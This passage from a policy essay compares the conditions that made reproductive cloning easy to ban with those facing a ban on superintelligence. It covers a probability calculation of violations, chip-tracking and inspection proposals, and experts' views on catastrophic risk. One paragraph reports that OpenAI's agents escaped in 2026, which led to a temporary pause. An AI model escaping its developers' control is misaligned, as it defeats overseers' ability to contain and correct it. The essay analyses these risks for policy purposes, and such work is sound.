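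Peter Barnett admits that there are no clear points of no return, and that governments may recognise one only after passing it. He argues that this is a reason to act early. An unknown deadline may be hard to legislate for, but the less demanding measures he recommends, such as tracking chips, do not require a date.

### The harm from one violation

Most countries may never have banned reproductive cloning, but this mattered little because a cloned child in one country would not have harmed people in another. Peter Barnett assumes, by contrast, that a catastrophically dangerous AI system built anywhere would threaten everyone.

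A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 195 countries, that each one without a ban has a 2 per cent chance every year of someone committing the forbidden act, and that bans work perfectly. If n countries have no ban, the expected number of such acts in t years is n × 0.02 × t, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿᵗ. The table compares a world without bans to one in which 190 countries have them, over twenty years.

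| | No bans | Bans in 190 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of violations | 78 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one violation | Almost 100% | 87% |
| Chance of a disaster if one violation in ten causes it | Over 99.9% | 18% |

Each cloning violation harms a few people, so the total harm depends on the number of violations. The bans prevent 76 of 78 violations, or 97 per cent of the harm, which a legislature could reasonably call a success. If a single violation endangers everyone, only the chance of at least one matters, and the same bans reduce it from near certainty to 87 per cent. If only one country had no ban, the chance would still be 33 per cent. With five countries without bans, keeping it below 1 per cent would require an annual chance of about one in 10,000 in each.

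The last row assumes that only one superintelligent system in ten would be disastrous. The incomplete set of bans would then reduce the risk from near certainty to 18 per cent, which is a large improvement but still not safe. The disagreement is over the one-in-ten figure. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, so he would choose a much lower figure for them and a higher one for careless developers. Browne would probably put it close to ten in ten.

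The calculation also treats all countries as equal, but most AI chips are in a few places. The absence of a ban in a country without large data centres therefore matters little for now, while a set of bans that left out the United States or China would hardly reduce the risk. This makes the task easier, because an agreement between those two governments, each bringing in its allies, might cover most of the danger. Peter Barnett thinks that such an agreement is plausible while the two countries dominate AI. But developers can move, as Clonaid and Zavos did, and an AI company with far more money would have more reason to look for a country willing to accept it. The chance of a violation in the last few countries without a ban would then rise as the others adopted one.

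### Conditions that policy could create

Governments did not create the conditions that made cloning easy to ban, but they could try to create some of them for superintelligence. The most promising is detectability. Peter Barnett recommends that governments find existing stocks of chips, require new chips to report their location with a device that the owner cannot switch off, and limit direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead. Export controls could keep chipmaking equipment in countries likely to accept inspections. These measures would not stop AI development, and he expects them to cost fairly little, but they would allow a later government to enforce a ban if it wanted one.

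Policy can also reduce what people would lose under a ban. If inspectors could tell from a chip's activity whether it was training a new model or running an existing one, governments could ban the training of new models and still let hospitals and offices use the AI they already have. The technology for this exists only in early versions. Without it, a cautious government might have to disconnect the chips altogether, and people would lose existing AI too.

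The rivalry between states is harder to change, but the nuclear arms treaties offer some precedent. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Peter Barnett suggests starting with something smaller, such as exchanging information on where the main AI data centres are. He also warns that either side might refuse to open military sites that contain AI chips, and that a war between the United States and China would end any chance of agreement.

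Policies that depend on public or commercial support become harder to secure as time passes. Research cloning seems to have become harder to ban once scientists found a use for it. AI has been useful for years, and as people, companies and armies rely on it more, they will think they have more to lose from a ban.

A law cannot make a dangerous system harmless to other countries, although better defences might limit the damage. Amodei expects AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If so, the countries with the most advanced systems could tolerate some gaps in other countries' laws, as countries did with cloning, but they would also have a reason to keep building more advanced systems.

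### Whether fear could replace low stakes

Banning reproductive cloning required almost no sacrifice, so legislators did not need a strong motive. A ban on superintelligence would require large sacrifices, and campaigners think fear of extinction can provide the stronger motive it needs. *If Anyone Builds It* treats the lack of this motive as the only real obstacle, arguing that people who say nobody can stop the race have not understood that nobody would live to enjoy the benefit they would be giving up. Peter Barnett adds that a government frightened enough to restrain its own companies would probably be frightened enough to enforce the rules on others.

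Some countries gave up research cloning on moral grounds despite its medical promise. Matthew Barnett's essay gives an example of military rivals also giving up something useful. Nuclear powers agreed to a moratorium on testing weapons above ground in 1958 and made it permanent by treaty in 1963, but they kept their weapons and went on testing underground. Fear can apparently lead rivals to accept a limit that leaves them most of what they want. A ban on superintelligence might be such a limit if it let them keep today's AI, unless they cared mainly about the next generation.

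Fear can also work against a ban, because a government that fears what its enemies might do with AI has a reason to build better AI itself. A government that fears nobody can control AI has a reason to stop everyone, including its own companies, but this fear is less common. Brian O'Neill, a computing professor at Quinnipiac, said of the September poll that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Amodei takes both dangers seriously and still concludes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

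Experts also disagree about how likely the danger is. In 2023, Matthew Barnett thought the arguments for catastrophe were abstract and had little to do with how real AI systems behaved. Part of that objection has been out of date since OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026. The company paused some of its work in response, which suggests that incidents can change behaviour in a way that arguments do not. But the pause was temporary, and a disastrous accident could happen without a frightening but harmless one coming first.

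Even so, Matthew Barnett saw a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would hold back advanced AI by law for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He listed the moratoriums on human cloning among his examples of temporary measures that had become indefinite. Unlike Colbourn, who feared that an AI ban would come too late, Barnett feared that it would last too long.

| Condition | Reproductive cloning | Superintelligence in late 2026 | What people dispute |
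|---|---|---|---|
| Little money or state power at stake | Few customers and no military use | $650 billion of planned spending by four companies; rivalry between the United States and China | Whether a ban would spare existing products, and whether any state could control superintelligence |
| Broad moral agreement | About nine in ten Americans opposed, whatever the wording | Most Americans want AI slowed or regulated; 21 to 68 per cent support a ban or pause, depending on the question | Whether voters would accept safety standards so strict that nobody could meet them |
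| Support from those who understand the technology | Scientists and industry backed a ban | Anthropic and OpenAI propose to slow or limit development; some leading scientists want a prohibition | Whether the companies' proposals prepare for a ban or replace it |
| A ban can spare work that people want | Yes, if it covers only implantation | Mostly not, because useful and dangerous abilities overlap | Whether regulators can separate narrow AI, such as medical tools, from the rest |
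| Slow, physical and hard to hide | Partly, since a private clinic could conceal a pregnancy | Training is hard to hide for now; copying a finished model is easy | How soon dangerous models will need only a few chips |
| One violation does limited harm | Yes | No, if a single system could endanger everyone | How likely any one system is to cause a disaster |
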